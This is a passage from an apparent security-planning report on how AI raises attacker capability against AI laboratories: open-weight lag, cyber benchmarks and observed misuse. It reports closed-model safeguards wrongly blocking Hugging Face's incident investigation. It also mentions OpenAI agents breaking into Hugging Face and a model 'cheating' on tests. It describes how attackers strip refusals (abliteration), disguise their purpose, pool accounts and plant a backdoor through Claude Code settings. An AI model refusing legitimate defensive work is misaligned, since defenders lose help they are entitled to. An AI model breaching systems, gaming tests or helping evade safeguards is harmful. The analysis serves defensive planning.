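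Its earlier forecasts were similar. In January 2024, the NCSC thought that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. In May 2025, it expected attackers to exploit known flaws more quickly by 2027. Attackers then already needed only days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, and City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* reports a warning that AI could cut this to hours. ExploitBench supports the warning as far as capability goes, since Mythos Preview typically took about two hours to get past V8's sandbox when it succeeded.

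The forecast of more attacks is harder to check. By May 2025, the number of "nationally significant" attacks had more than doubled in a year, but that total includes attacks that didn't use AI. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro. The NCSC's review of the previous year counted 429 that needed support and 204 that were nationally significant. Unless the NCSC changed how it classifies incidents, the number of serious attacks fell in a year when the horizon grew several times over. The fall shows that a rising horizon need not produce more serious incidents within a year, but it doesn't show that AI is useless to attackers, because nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without it.

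The NCSC found a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, soon after the count ended, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, a Brazilian news report. Attackers used automated security-testing tools against organisations' internet-facing systems, and some services went down or were breached. None of the vulnerabilities was new, but attackers could now work faster and more persistently at low cost, which is close to what the NCSC had predicted.

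Its emphasis on known flaws is a weaker guide for an AI laboratory because it describes the typical attack on a British organisation. A laboratory has to plan for unusual attackers, including states that would spend heavily to get its weights. In July, OpenAI's own models used zero-days to break into Hugging Face. A week before the annual report, governments and companies were rushing to fix two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Researchers had found the flaws with AI help.

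A forecast to 2028 also spans a great deal of technical change. At AISI's February rate, the horizon would grow about 34-fold in two years; at the November 2025 rate, it would grow eightfold. According to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026), the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June 2026 that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years". The NCSC's assessment came out about a month before the Zero Energy results, which the agency's Peter Haigh called a major step change. According to Engadget, the NCSC responded to those results by advising organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

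## Open-weight models as the attacker floor

AISI's time-horizon curve follows the most capable models, which are closed. A criminal who uses one must get past the developer's safeguards and may lose the account at any time. The share of the growth in attack skill that has reached a laboratory's likely attackers therefore depends on the open-weight models they can run themselves.

The attacker floor is the least capability that a planner can assume any motivated attacker has. The strongest open-weight models set it, because an attacker can download one from a public website, run it on private or rented machines, and leave no account for the developer to inspect. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, says that a developer that releases weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, improve the model's safeguards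 or withdraw the model. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, adds that investigators will find it hard to trace an attack to a particular open model.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests before release provides only weak protection. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose but none of ten exploit-building tasks. Users can also alter the weights to remove refusals, a technique known as abliteration. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated".

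The floor can rise but not fall, because people who have downloaded a model keep their copies even if the developer deletes its own or a government bans the model. Better defences can reduce what attackers achieve with the model, but don't remove their access to it.

### A delayed copy of the frontier

Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by a number of months that testers can estimate. They take an open model's score, find the closed model that first reached about the same score, and count the months between the two release dates. This open-weight lag connects the floor to the frontier:

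floor(t) = frontier(t − lag)

If the lag is five months, any motivated attacker in December 2026 can use an open-weight model roughly as capable as the best closed model was in July. By the same estimate, attackers will be able to download rough equivalents of today's best closed models in the spring, so planners can prepare for them without guessing how fast the frontier will move in between.

A given lag in months means a larger gap in skill when the frontier moves faster. At AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months, a model four months behind has a time horizon 55 percent as long as the frontier's, and a model seven months behind has one 36 percent as long. If frontier progress speeds up and the lag stays the same, the gap widens, but the attacker floor also rises faster a few months later.

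When open models' lag behind the frontier shrinks, the floor rises faster than the frontier. AISI put the lag at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and at four to seven months in July 2026. Using the midpoints, the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5 in roughly a year, so open models covered about 14.5 months of frontier progress in 12 months. If the frontier's horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would have grown about 5.9-fold in that year, and the floor's about 8.5-fold.

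The lag between frontier and open-weight models grows by a day every day until another strong open model is released, and then it drops. Testers usually measure an open model soon after its release, when the lag is near its shortest. A planner who uses their figures will tend to expect attackers to catch up slightly too soon, which is safer than expecting it too late.

### Measurements in 2026

For its July comparison, AISI chose two candidates for the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, the latter from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at each of four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

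The open models did worse on AISI's cyber ranges, which require a long attack. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the strongest model of its time. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also could not tell whether a stalled model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

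The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn patched Chrome flaws into exploits, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and it completed one run in ten. It was the first open-weight model known to complete that range, about three months after Mythos Preview did.

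Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Z.ai's June model, GLM-5.2, showed technical depth similar to that of closed models on short tasks but solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. It often completed the reconnaissance or the first exploit and then failed to build on it. GLM-5.3, released in August, completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in these runs the model used a foothold in one application to reach internal services and coordinated work across several machines. Irregular had seen closed models begin a similar progression with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

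Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and found almost the same results (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). In July, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 built a single complete exploit on that benchmark.

In November, Vals, which evaluates AI models, published tests on two simulated company networks it had built. In one, the models had to break in through a public website, a stage that AISI's ranges skip. In the other, they had to compromise one company to reach another. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency relaying a report in *WIRED*, says the best performer was GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only through a restricted programme. An unspecified DeepSeek model came close overall and cost $2 to $3 per attempt, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model.

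A Security, an Israeli company that sells AI security tools, planted flaws in small web applications with realistic defences. It tested seven models in its own four-agent attack system. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the two Chinese open-weight models matched or beat all five closed ones, which came from Google, xAI and OpenAI.

| Tester (2026) | What it measured | Open-weight result | Closed comparison |
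|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Short attack tasks | GLM-5.2, V4-Pro | Level with models 4 to 5 months older |
| AISI, July | The Last Ones, steps completed | GLM-5.2 | Level with a model almost 7 months older |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | ExploitBench score | Kimi K3: 32.2 percent | Leading US models: 76.2 percent on average |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | The Last Ones, complete runs | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | Best model: 7 of 10 |
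| Anthropic, September | ExploitBench, complete exploits | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Irregular, October | Multi-stage scenarios | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different test |
| Vals, November | Goals in two simulated networks | DeepSeek: 73 percent | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: 81 percent |
| A Security, November | Planted flaws found per run | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 93 percent | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 86 percent |

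### Why the results disagree

Open models do best when a test consists of short, separate tasks. A Security's system gave each model a list of 100 leads to check, so a mistake on one did not affect the next. Vals found a wider gap in its harder scenario, where the attack ran from one company's network into another's. OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 goals, and DeepSeek's reached 21. Small test sets can also exaggerate a difference. Each of A Security's applications contained 14 flaws, so scores of 93 percent and 86 percent differ by one flaw.

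Some testers count a task as solved if the model succeeds once, while others report how often it succeeds. GLM-5.3's total of three scenarios counts any it completed at least once. An unreliable model can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. Kimi K3 succeeded in 10 percent of its attempts at The Last Ones, and at that rate 20 independent attempts would give an 88 percent chance of at least one success. If each failure had an even chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good, the same model would get through only 18 percent of the time, while a model that succeeds six times in ten would get through 75 percent of the time. Open models are therefore closer to closed ones against an unmonitored network than against a laboratory with a good security team. Repeated attempts also don't help a model that always stalls at the same step.

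The measured gap depends as much on which closed model is used for comparison. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3, released in August, with Mythos Preview, announced in April. The difference between 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts is small enough to be chance, so the comparison suggests a lag of about four months. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, reached the same figure for GLM-5.3, according to AsiaOne. Vals compared DeepSeek with GPT-6 Sol, so the eight-point gap it found does not show how far DeepSeek trails the Astra models that solved Zero Energy.

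Tests also differ in whether the closed models' safeguards are on. AISI and CAISI turn them off to measure the most a model can do, which is the right comparison for predicting future open models. An ordinary criminal gets the public version, which may refuse to help, so an open model that trails by five months can already be the better tool for them.

The software around the model can hide differences between models or create them. A Security's four-agent system did part of the planning that a model working alone would have to do, and the company's cost figures left out the cost of finding leads. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI and AISI published two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 in the same month, 21 percent and 24 percent, so differences of a few points between reports mean little.

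Models may also have seen the test material in training. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reports that in about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on a remembered version of the code. Sometimes this gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported what the model had already found. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, and closed models do it too. This recall casts some doubt on GLM-5.3's parity with Mythos Preview, since ExploitBench uses old flaws and OpenAI's models did far worse on new ones. A Security built its applications for the test, so its results are less open to this objection.

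Several of the testers had something to gain. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues for caution about open releases, so it has a reason to present GLM-5.3 as dangerous. A Security benefits if buyers believe its system works well with cheap models. The government bodies have no product to sell, and their estimates of four to seven months are the best basis for planning. Anthropic's result is more credible because it agrees with theirs.

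### Where the delay rule fails

The rule assumes that open models eventually repeat whatever closed models do. AISI warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 seemed to justify the warning, because it did well on general tests but poorly at building exploits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable, another Anthropic model. The Decoder suggested this could explain the gap, because Anthropic's service blocks advanced attack requests and a model trained on its answers would learn little about building exploits.

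If this explanation held generally, open models would trail closed ones by more in attack skill than in overall ability. GLM-5.2 is evidence against it. CAISI judged that it matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability, and Opus 4.6, a model only four months older, in attack skill. GLM-5.3 then largely closed the gap to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Open models have so far reproduced much of the April jump in exploit building, but nobody has published evidence that they match GPT-6 Astra's performance on Zero Energy.

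The lag also differs between skills. GLM-5.3 was about four months behind in building exploits, while GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind in long attacks. A planner can estimate a separate lag for each skill, then check which skill an attacker would need most. An employee who already has an account on the right machine needs an exploit, and open models lag less in building those. An outsider who has to cross several parts of a laboratory's network also needs to sustain a long attack, where open models are further behind.

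Some attackers fall below the floor because they lack the hardware to run large open-weight models. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion weights, according to Irregular. At one byte per weight, it would barely fit on four 192-gigabyte chips, and Kimi K3 needs 15 of the same chips. Amateurs can pay a company to run GLM-5.2 for them, and RAND's $1,000 budget for OC1 attackers would buy 21 full-length runs at Z.ai's advertised price. But the hosting company can close their accounts, as a closed model's developer can, so they lose some of the privacy that makes open weights attractive.

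Smaller models weaken the hardware constraint. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices, the run cost $20.40. The human attention came from Anthropic's researchers, though, who may accomplish more in 20 minutes than an amateur would in several hours.

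### Astra-level open models in 2027

Peter Haigh of the NCSC applied the delay rule to the Zero Energy results. He cited a lag of four to six months and concluded that open models with attack skills comparable to Astra's would probably appear "during 2027", according to Help Net Security. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so that lag would put their arrival between January and March 2027. The ten-month lag that AISI measured for some models in 2025 would put it in July. Haigh's forecast is cautious, because it would hold even with a lag of well over a year.

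A similar forecast from earlier in 2026 has held up fairly well. In June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put open models five to seven months behind frontier models. AISI expected open models to catch up with Mythos, which, counting from April, meant between September and November. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in August, a little early, but it still fell well short on long attacks.

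The Astra forecast is less certain for that reason. Zero Energy is a long attack, and open models have trailed most on long attacks. An open model might match Astra on benchmark exploits by March and still fail Zero Energy until the autumn. A laboratory whose upgrade will take a year would finish after both dates.

### Four difficult cases

Many criminals will go on using stolen passwords and old tools because these still work, so the floor can't be used to predict what they will do. AISI's list of barriers, quoted by Mathur, includes putting a model's capability to practical use, which will take some groups months. Others will buy ready-made tools. De Gregorio mentions Xanthorox AI, which appeared on criminal forums in early 2025 as a model built for attacks and meant to run on private machines.

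The floor remains useful even if most attackers fall below it, because a few capable attackers can account for most of the risk. Suppose a laboratory expects 50 attempts a year, and attackers with old tools succeed 0.2 percent of the time. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 9.5 percent. If five of the 50 attackers start using a current open model and their chance of success rises to 5 percent, the yearly risk triples to 29 percent, and a laboratory that planned only for the other 45 would miss most of it.

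Further training can raise the floor after a release. According to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from additional training. Its scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled in two months. Z.ai used its own staff and chips, but anyone with enough of both could have started from the public GLM-5.2 weights. A test at release therefore gives a lower bound on what people can eventually do with a model. CAISI tested only versions with their trained-in refusals intact, and Anthropic found that it could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while the model still did most ordinary tasks normally.

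Better supporting software has a similar effect, and it spreads more easily than extra training because it needs few chips. A planner can allow for both by assuming the floor will rise somewhat between open releases. Nobody has measured how much it rises, and the GLM-5.3 example probably overstates what a criminal group could manage.

The open-weight floor is too low for a state attacker. An intelligence service may have its own closed model, or early access to one from a domestic company, so its lag behind the frontier could be zero. It also has skilled people to direct the work. Alex Zenla, co-founder of the security company Edera, warns in Mediafax that American laboratories may hold stronger systems than they have released. Foreign laboratories may do the same, in which case comparisons between released models leave out the strongest tools that some governments can use. A laboratory planning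 for OC4 or OC5 should base its estimate of the attacker on closed frontier models plus human expertise, rather than on the best open-weight model.

Criminals and spies can also get temporary access to closed models by stealing accounts, or by disguising their purpose, as the group behind the Claude Code campaign did. This puts them above the floor until the developer ends their access. Attackers other than states can therefore have better models than open-weight ones, but this doesn't justify raising the floor to the frontier for every attacker.

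Stolen weights have no such time limit. If the thief published them, the lag would drop to zero for everyone with enough chips. A planner who relies on a lag of several months is therefore also relying on every leading laboratory to keep its weights secure.

### The argument over open release

Defenders have good reasons to want open models. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, it tried to reverse-engineer parts of the attack with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models, CBS News reports.

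In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that openness lets more people find and repair flaws. An organisation can run an open model on its own machines without sending secret code to another company, and the provider can't suddenly change or discontinue it. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that the organisation also takes on duties a provider would otherwise perform, such as logging, monitoring and access control. Low prices also help small defenders, a point that Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, makes about companies that want to test their own systems.

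Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a reply to the letter days later. The companies had argued that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, but he thought it at least as likely that they make safeguards harder to develop. AISI accepts that open models have real benefits, including for its own safety research, but calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Both sides have a financial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open ones.

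The disagreement over open release depends partly on whether defenders can get the same help from closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic give registered organisations access to their strongest attack-capable models. This access is a reasonable substitute for open-weight models at a large software company that can qualify, but a poor one at a small firm that can't or a company that may not send its code outside. Closed developers could weaken the case for open release by approving more defenders and by recognising when a user is investigating an incident.

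The danger added by an open-weight release depends on what attackers could already download. Once one open model can build a certain kind of exploit, a second model with the same ability adds little danger, though it may still help defenders. The strongest open release from any developer sets the floor, so a model that surpasses it raises the floor for everyone. GLM-5.3 did this for exploit building. If Z.ai had withheld the weights, the floor for that skill would have stayed lower, but only until another developer caught up.

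De Gregorio proposes restricting specific dangerous abilities instead of whole models, for example by publishing a model's core and keeping the parts most useful for attacks behind stricter controls. He concedes that this is technically difficult, and Z.ai's experience suggests it may be even harder. The company reports that GLM-5.3's attack skills grew faster than expected as it scaled up the model's further training. If those skills come from general improvements in programming, a developer may be unable to leave them out without making the model worse at ordinary work.

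Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it announced the model in August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter item from DeepLearning.AI, adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. The delay gave those partners a head start, but it was shorter than the 21 days that RAND's SL2 allows for installing a critical update, so a laboratory that took the full 21 days could still have been running unpatched software when the weights came out.

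## How far AI strengthens each kind of attacker

A criminal can rent machines and run GLM-5.3, which nearly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits. RAND's attacker grades, OC1 to OC5, also depend on people, time, money, infrastructure and legal powers. AI moves an attacker up a grade only if it makes up for what the attacker lacks.

### What AI can supply

The verdicts in this table are judgements based on tests and threat reports, not measurements.

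| Ingredient | Effect of AI | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Supplies much of it | Someone still has to choose targets and check results |
| Staff | Supplies it for digital work | People still deal with victims, recruits and accomplices |
| Time | Shortens the work | Waiting for someone else to act takes as long as before |
| Money | Cheapens exploits and labour | Bribes and chips cost the same |
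| Infrastructure | Cheapens building and running it | Access gained over decades stays out of reach |
| Insiders | Cheapens finding and approaching them | They still have to agree, or get hired |
| Physical reach | Leaves it alone | |
| Legal protection | Leaves it alone | |

Anthropic engineers with no formal security training got a working exploit overnight, and attackers seem to benefit from AI in a similar way. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each user's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The median user had asked Claude for help with 16 techniques, a range that five years ago might have pointed to a well-funded operation.

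Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score, which adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in it. This suggests that even unskilled attackers can get help with dangerous work. But the score measures how worrying the misuse was, not whether an attack succeeded.

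Attackers also need some skill to tell good results from bad. After patches for two PHP flaws came out in October 2026, hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online, and defenders had to check each one, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). An amateur who relied on a model could waste weeks on similar failures.

If a model does a share f of the work and people do the rest at their usual pace, each person can do 1/(1 − f) times as much. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, which would make each person five to ten times as productive. At 90 percent, one person could do as much as an OC3 group of ten, and an OC4 team of 100 could do as much as OC5's 1,000. The formula overstates the gain if the remaining tenth of the work needs several different specialists.

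Infrastructure is harder for AI to replace. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants (hidden devices or programs that give lasting access). AI can help write the software that runs such a network. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes APT27, a China-linked group, using Gemini to speed up work on a program that probably manages relay devices that hide the source of its traffic. But a model cannot give a new attacker the access that a state has spent twenty years building.

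AI does not help an attacker who needs to be in the building. RAND mentions a USB cable, on sale for $180, that gives an outsider full remote control of a device. Such tools were cheap before AI, and the attacker still needs someone to plug them in. AI also cannot give a criminal the right to intercept communications. Only states can claim to hack legitimately, as Lohn notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), though some criminals live in countries that shield them from prosecution abroad.

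Insiders may gain the most from AI. Lohn points out that they can do great damage with little technical ability, because they already have access to the organisation. A good model also gives them much of the skill they lack, so they do not need to recruit anyone who might report the plan.

### What attackers have done with AI

Google's reports show attackers handing more of the work to models. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware in real operations that used AI to change its behaviour while running. In May 2026, the group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. Google may have prevented this by finding the exploit first and working with the software's maker.

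The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. It worked only for someone who already had a valid login. Google had high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and build the exploit, because the script contained an invented severity score and textbook-style explanations. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw.

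By November 2026, Google had evidence of attackers finding and exploiting flaws with no human involved in those two stages. The evidence came from an exposed server that held stolen data and a system called exploit_agent. The system used several models to compare popular web applications before and after a patch, write an exploit and launch it. A note on the server described it as a pilot, and its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguishes this from a fully automated intrusion.

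Other attackers have adopted free AI tools made for testing an organisation's defences. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against banks, governments, defence firms and others. Google found that these tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to detect. This fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was barely better at evasion than the model before it.

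State-backed groups use AI for much the same work. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits. A group that Google suspects of links to China used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. North Korea's fake IT workers use chatbots to write their résumés and sound convincing in interviews.

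Another group with suspected North Korean links used AI-generated photographs to pose as recruiters and trick staff at cryptocurrency companies into running harmful scripts. Once inside, it changed the Claude Code settings in the companies' code repositories so that starting Claude Code would download a backdoor, a hidden way back in. AI laboratories also have engineers who take calls from recruiters and use coding assistants, so the same approach could work on them.

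Many attackers still use models mainly to prepare for attacks. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 69 percent used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5 percent used it for lateral movement. Attacks on Windows domains and cloud systems were also rarer than in ordinary break-ins. Few of these attackers had tried to attack a Windows domain, but the Astra models have since done so in a test on Zero Energy, a Windows network.

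The pattern may be changing. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the study to 56.1 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the figures do not describe all misuse of Claude.

### Old techniques, used faster

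Attackers have mostly used AI to speed up techniques that already worked, as the NCSC expected. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that most successful attacks still use known flaws, weak credentials or deception. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks attackers are exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a much larger scale, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*.

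Symantec, a security company, saw the same mix of old methods and new speed when it set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that an attack agent sent the decoy its full instructions, which were to look for targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and credentials, and install programs that earn cryptocurrency. The agent had about 74 tools and could take up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval.

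Symantec judged that the techniques were not new, but that combining them in one agent lowered the skill needed for a broad campaign. The decoy did not carry out the instructions, so the capture shows what the operators wanted but not how well the agent worked. The operators aimed to make money from many badly protected machines, which is very different from stealing one laboratory's weights.

New techniques may also be under-reported, because quiet and unusual attacks are the hardest to find. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The count does not show how many involved AI, and August may have been an unusual month. Still, a laboratory that expects state attackers faces threats beyond known flaws.

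### Getting access to closed models

An attacker who wants a better model than the open-weight ones has to get access to a service that bans misuse, and the simplest way is to lie about the purpose. Google saw a group it tracks as UNC2814 tell Gemini to act as a security expert while the group researched flaws in routers and other devices.

Some attackers prepare for bans by keeping many accounts. Google saw one group linked to China try to use a program that automatically opened premium accounts and cancelled them at once. Another pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single connection. A ban then removes only one of the attacker's accounts. Pooling could also make misuse harder to spot, because each developer sees only part of the work.

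Others use access that somebody else pays for. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly from people or programs looking for exposed models or trying stolen keys. In another case, criminals used leaked credentials to make millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before the owner revoked the credentials. Google also found shops, which it calls "LLM Mixers", that sell stolen access and models with bypassed safeguards for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens.

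GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, which would cost between $7 and about $1,830 at those prices. Even the higher figure is within OC2's $10,000 budget, but the shops may not sell a model that good.

AI developers' threat reports cover only the activity that the developers can see. Anthropic studied banned Claude accounts, so its figures leave out attackers who used only GPT, Gemini or an open-weight model. Google has a wider view because it also investigates break-ins. In May, for example, it found a zero-day exploit that it did not think Gemini had helped with. An intelligence service running its own model does not appear in any developer's records. The reports are therefore good evidence that attackers use AI in particular ways, but poor evidence of how common each use is, especially among the strongest attackers.

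### Three attackers

People disagree about which attackers gain most from AI. Some think it helps the weakest most, because they start with the least skill. Others think it mainly gives strong attackers more speed and scale. A third view is that it lets everyone attack more targets without getting much deeper into any one of them. Lohn examined dozens of arguments about cyber conflict and found no single answer to whether AI favours attack or defence. Imagining particular attackers makes the three views easier to judge.

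A lone criminal with an open-weight model and OC2's budget can pay for about 217 full-length runs of GLM-5.2. If she makes one attempt on each of 200 badly defended businesses and 5 percent succeed, she gets into ten of them. If she makes all 200 attempts on one laboratory, its defenders can learn from each failure and shut her out. AI helps her a great deal, as the first view predicts, but she will make more money by attacking many weak targets than by attacking a laboratory. If she works at the laboratory, her attempts start from a much better position.

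**A ransomware group with stolen access to a closed model** already has skilled people and servers, so the model mainly lets it attack more victims at once. Losing an account after a day delays the group only a little, because it can keep its notes on its own machines and continue from another account. People still have to negotiate with victims and move the money. If that is a third of the work, even a perfect model can't make the group more than three times as productive. The group has little reason to spend months attacking a well-defended laboratory unless it can sell the model weights or demand a ransom for them.

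**A state service with its own models** needs no stolen accounts, faces no refusals, and already has experts who can direct the models. If each operation independently has a 5 percent chance of success and AI lets the same staff mount 40 a year against a laboratory instead of 20, the chance of getting in at least once that year rises from 64 to 87 percent, even if no single operation is any better. The service also wants particular secrets, so it has reason to use the extra capacity to get deeper into one target.

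The view that AI mainly increases the number of targets fits most attacks observed so far, but it fits this state service badly. Espionage also produces less public evidence than crime. Groups linked to China were pooling accounts on American AI services in early 2026, which suggests that they lacked equally good models of their own. But these groups may be worse equipped than China's best intelligence units.

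### A verdict for each grade

| Grade | Judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OC2 | Reaches OC3 in technical work against weakly monitored networks, but lacks its infrastructure and experience | Model tests and observed attacks |
| OC3, criminal groups | Stay at OC3 but reach more victims, and come closer to OC4 in finding zero-days | Observed attacks, and the cost of finding flaws in tests |
| OC3, insiders | Gain the most, because they already have the access that a model cannot supply | Reasoning from exploit tests |
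| OC4 | Stays at OC4 but can run more operations with the same staff | Anthropic's estimate for one campaign, and reasoning |
| OC5 | Works faster, and may attack more often | Almost entirely reasoning |

The verdict on OC2 is the firmest, because tests and observed attacks both support it. The verdicts on OC4 and OC5 could be wrong in either direction. AI might add little to teams that already have the best experts and tools, or it might remove the shortage of experts that limits how many operations they can run. RAND thinks that even the most advanced states mount OC5 operations infrequently. If AI made these operations cheaper, a laboratory could face the strongest kind of attack more often, even if no attacker changed grade.

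A planner who moved every attacker up one grade would therefore overestimate some threats. An OC3 group with AI may have an OC4 team's supply of zero-days, but it still can't tap the laboratory's phone lines as a state can. RAND's method allows for this difference because it scores each attack route separately. If experts decided that criminal groups could obtain zero-days in bulk, defences against bulk zero-day attacks would become part of SL3, while defences against the routes that only a state can use would stay at the higher levels.

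## Why security measures lose value at different speeds

AI helps with some kinds of attack far more than others, so it weakens some of a laboratory's defences and barely affects others. A laboratory deciding what to buy first therefore needs to know which measures will still work against more capable attackers.

Security depreciation is the loss of a measure's protective effect as attackers improve and the measure stays the same. The effect is the share of otherwise successful attempts that the measure stops. If a monitoring system stopped 90 percent of such attempts in 2025 and stops 60 percent in 2027, it has lost a third of its effect. That figure understates the added risk to the laboratory, because the share of attempts that get through has quadrupled, from 10 percent to 40.

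Results from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, come close to a direct measurement of how much value defences lose as AI models improve. With the same defences in place, the network stopped every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 but only four in ten by the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview.

Protection can also weaken for reasons that have nothing to do with better attackers:

- **Wear.** A lock breaks, or the only analyst who understood the alarms leaves. Repairing the lock or training a successor restores the protection.
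- **Misconfiguration.** Somebody sets a measure up wrongly, as the builders of the Zero Energy range did with its router. Correcting the setting gives the protection that the designers intended.
- **A change in what the measure protects.** A laboratory moves a much stronger model into the same storage, and better-funded thieves take an interest. The storage stops the same attackers as before, but they are no longer the ones who matter.

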